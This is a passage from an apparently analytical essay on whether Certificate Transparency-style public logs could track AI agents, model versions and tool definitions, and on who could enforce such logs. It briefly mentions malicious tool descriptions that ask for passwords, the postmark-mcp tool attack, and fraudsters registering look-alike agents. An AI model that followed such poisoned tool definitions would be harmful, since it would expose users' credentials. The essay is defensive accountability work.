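The maker of an agent's software is in much the same position with tools as a browser maker is with certificates. The software fetches the tool definitions and passes them to the model, so it could leave out any definition that was not in a log. The `go` command does this for code by default. By contrast, *MCP-38* notes that agent software does not even alert users when a tool definition changes. The official MCP Registry could not serve as the log in its present form, because outsiders cannot verify its history.

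A maker of agent software that blocked working but unlogged tools would risk losing users to a rival that accepted them. Chrome could take that risk because so many people used it, but perhaps no agent software has a comparable share. The maker could start with a mild penalty, as Google did in 2015. It could also give business customers a setting that blocks unlogged tools. The furniture maker might well turn this on for an agent that spends its money.

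The market for models is concentrated, though the market for agent software may not be. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused calls from unregistered agents, most of the agents in the AI Agent Index would have to register or find another model.

However, a model company sees a customer's account and a stream of requests, and one account may serve hundreds of agents. An operator could run an unregistered agent through a registered agent's account, or switch to a model it can download and run itself. Model companies also earn money from the requests they would have to refuse. They could not enforce a log of model versions, because they would be checking their own entries. The customer's software would have to refuse to send requests to an unlogged version, as an iPhone refuses to send requests to Private Cloud Compute servers whose software is not publicly logged.

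A cloud provider could require registration before letting a customer run an agent on its computers. This would cover some agents that no supplier or website gets to accept or reject, but not agents on personal computers. The provider would also have to distinguish agents from other programs, perhaps without being able to see what the customer was running. In the Hugging Face case, a check by the model company would not have added an independent party, because OpenAI had both made the model and run the test.

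### Public buyers and regulators

Governments can refuse unregistered systems without waiting for a dominant company to act. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU database must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. This is the closest legal counterpart to Chrome's rule, but officials have to check the database themselves, whereas Chrome checks every page automatically. Like the database, the rule will not apply until the postponed high-risk duties take effect, and it is unlikely to cover an ordinary purchasing agent.

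Courtney and colleagues argue that regulators are moving towards compulsory proof of agents' identity, citing Article 50 of the AI Act and a US government centre's request in early 2026 for public comments on securing agents. Neither supports so strong a conclusion. Article 50 mostly concerns telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or its output, which does not require a registry, and a request for comments imposes no duty. Zhang cites the Act's rules that high-risk systems must record events automatically and that the records must be kept for at least six months. Those records can stay private, so they would not help an outsider trace dependencies.

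A public buyer such as a ministry could act sooner by requiring in its contracts that every agent it buys have a log entry naming the model version and the outside tools. The rule would bind only the ministry's suppliers, but a supplier that registered an agent for the ministry might use the same agent for other customers. The ministry would need staff or software to check the entries, because the rule will not make a careless supplier register if nobody checks.

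### Recognizing a false entry

A company can recognize a false agent registration at its own domain, as a bank can recognize a false certificate. But the long delay in noticing Fina's certificates suggests that many companies won't check the log, and a company may have many more agents than websites. The system that deploys the furniture maker's agents also has to submit their registrations, so it could keep a list of them and automatically flag any log entry for the company's domain that isn't on the list. This check would miss the look-alike supplier, which registers under a different domain.

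Tool descriptions are easier to judge, since any reader can recognize one that asks for passwords. Hosted models are the hardest to judge, because an AI company could log one version and serve another, and nobody outside the company could tell from the log entry.

### What the entry fixes

A certificate states the link between a key and a domain, which is what a browser relies on. Customers of an AI agent, however, care mostly about how it behaves, which a name or a hash does not describe. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a program that checks requests to an AI system against a written policy and signs a record of each decision. The program records the model name the caller supplies without verifying it. Beshane also points out that a signature does not prove that a model or a policy ran correctly.

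CT has a similar limit and is still useful. The phishing site that put "paypal" in its name had a genuine certificate, because a certificate doesn't show that a site is honest. An agent log could also do a narrow task well, such as establishing which domain's controller is responsible for an agent. Customers would be wrong to take an entry as evidence that an agent is safe.

For hosted models and remote tools, an entry by itself also doesn't show what is running on the company's computers.

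### Penalties

A CA that loses browsers' trust can go out of business, as DigiNotar did. If a website blocks an agent, the agent's operator can buy a new domain and return the same day. Web Bot Auth gives websites no way to warn each other. Payment networks can penalize an operator more heavily, because a new identity takes longer to obtain. If Visa withdrew its approval, the operator would have to go through approval again, and connecting to the first test system alone takes about 10 business days, according to Visa's documentation.

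Someone also has to discipline the registries. Courtney and colleagues plan a shared list of compliant registries' root certificates, governed by a body like the CA/Browser Forum. This comparison omits the role of browser makers, who decide which CAs to remove, while the Forum agrees on rules. In ANS, whoever controlled the shared list would have the power to remove a careless registry.

Browsers can stop trusting a certificate authority, but nobody has comparable power over companies that serve models. A customer who proves that a company has switched models can complain, sue or leave. Directories can remove a malicious tool, but copies that people have already installed may keep working, as they did after the postmark-mcp attack.

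| Condition | Agent registrations | Model versions | Tool endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable issuers | Only for agents that need others' acceptance | Yes for hosted models; often not for downloadable ones | Often not, but a log of downloadable code can do without them |
| Refusal of unlogged items | Payment networks refuse unapproved agents, using private registries | Apple's and WhatsApp's apps refuse unlogged server software; most model users have no such check | Possible, as Go shows for code |
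| Recognition of false entries | Yes for a company's own domain; no for look-alikes | Publishers can spot false signatures; a switched hosted model needs attestation or tests | Yes for obviously malicious descriptions |
| Entry fixes what matters | It fixes who declared which version, but not behaviour | Yes for the identity of downloadable weights; only with attestation for hosted models | It fixes the description or the package, but not remote code |
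| Penalties | Weak on the open web, stronger in payment networks | Customers can complain, sue or leave | Directories can remove a tool, but not installed copies |

### A log or an ordinary database

For some of these purposes, an ordinary database may be enough. A shop that asks Visa whether an agent is approved already relies on Visa to handle the payment. A database gives the shop a current answer, and Visa can correct mistakes, delete old records and keep its customers' names private. Even the ANS registry keeps applications in progress in a database that it can edit, and an entry becomes permanent only when it reaches the log.

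Speed is a poor reason to choose a database over a log. In one of Beshane's tests, his program handled about 27,000 requests a second when it signed each record without waiting for the disk, and about 240 when it waited for the disk to confirm each record. Building and signing a Merkle tree over 100,000 records took less than a tenth of a second. Most of the delay came from the disk, and a database that confirmed every record separately would also have to wait for it.

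The better argument for a database is that a Merkle tree adds little protection when one party controls everything. Zhang's system, PunkGo, records an agent's actions on its owner's computer in the same kind of tree that CT uses. But Zhang acknowledges that anyone with full control of the computer could alter the stored records and rebuild the tree. Others could detect the change only if someone else had kept an earlier tree head. Beshane similarly concludes that, without an outside witness, his own program's signed records cannot rule out a second version of the history or show that nothing is missing.

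A log is therefore worth the extra work only if outsiders keep its tree heads and have a reason to check the operator. They may have a reason even when the operator is honest. The Dutch government trusted DigiNotar, but an intruder controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's records.

The operator may also be a party to a dispute. Suppose a payment network approves a fraudulent agent in March and removes it in April, and a shop then claims for its losses. If the network has only a database, it controls the main evidence of when the agent was approved. If it had sent a tree head to independent witnesses every day, it could not change the March record without detection. It could send the tree heads without publishing the entries. A database is enough if a shop only needs to know whether an agent is approved today.

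### A log before anyone enforces it

CT began as a voluntary system, and Google could later require logging because working logs already existed. A voluntary log of agents would likewise let engineers find faults before a mistake could cut off somebody's business. Its entries would also be useful from the start in disputes about what an operator had declared.

The main objection is that careful operators will register and dishonest ones will stay out. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, of which 990 are honest and 10 are fraudulent. If 600 honest agents and one fraudulent agent register, 390 honest and nine fraudulent agents remain unregistered, so only about 2% of the unregistered agents are fraudulent. A supplier that refused unregistered agents would turn away 390 honest customers to avoid nine fraudulent ones, so it would probably accept unregistered agents.

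As more operators register, the supplier loses fewer honest customers by refusing unlogged agents. If 980 of the honest agents were in the log, only 19 agents would remain outside it. Nine of those would be fraudulent, so the supplier would lose ten honest customers. Firefox was in a similar position when it began to reject unlogged certificates.

Fraudsters would respond by registering too. The log would still be useful, because a fraudulent registration in the furniture maker's name would be public and the furniture maker could find it. A fraudster with a look-alike domain would be harder to catch. Refusing unregistered agents would help more by making registrations public than by keeping agents out, so the benefit would still depend on people reading the log.

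A voluntary log can also do harm before anyone enforces it. Its members reveal information to competitors and attackers, and readers may mistake a partial list for a complete one. These harms are easier to justify if the first entries contain only the agent's name, version and operator, and not its suppliers. It also helps if somebody is likely to enforce the log later. Operators of endpoints that only software uses could enforce it without turning people away, and payment networks could do so by adding one requirement to their existing approval process.
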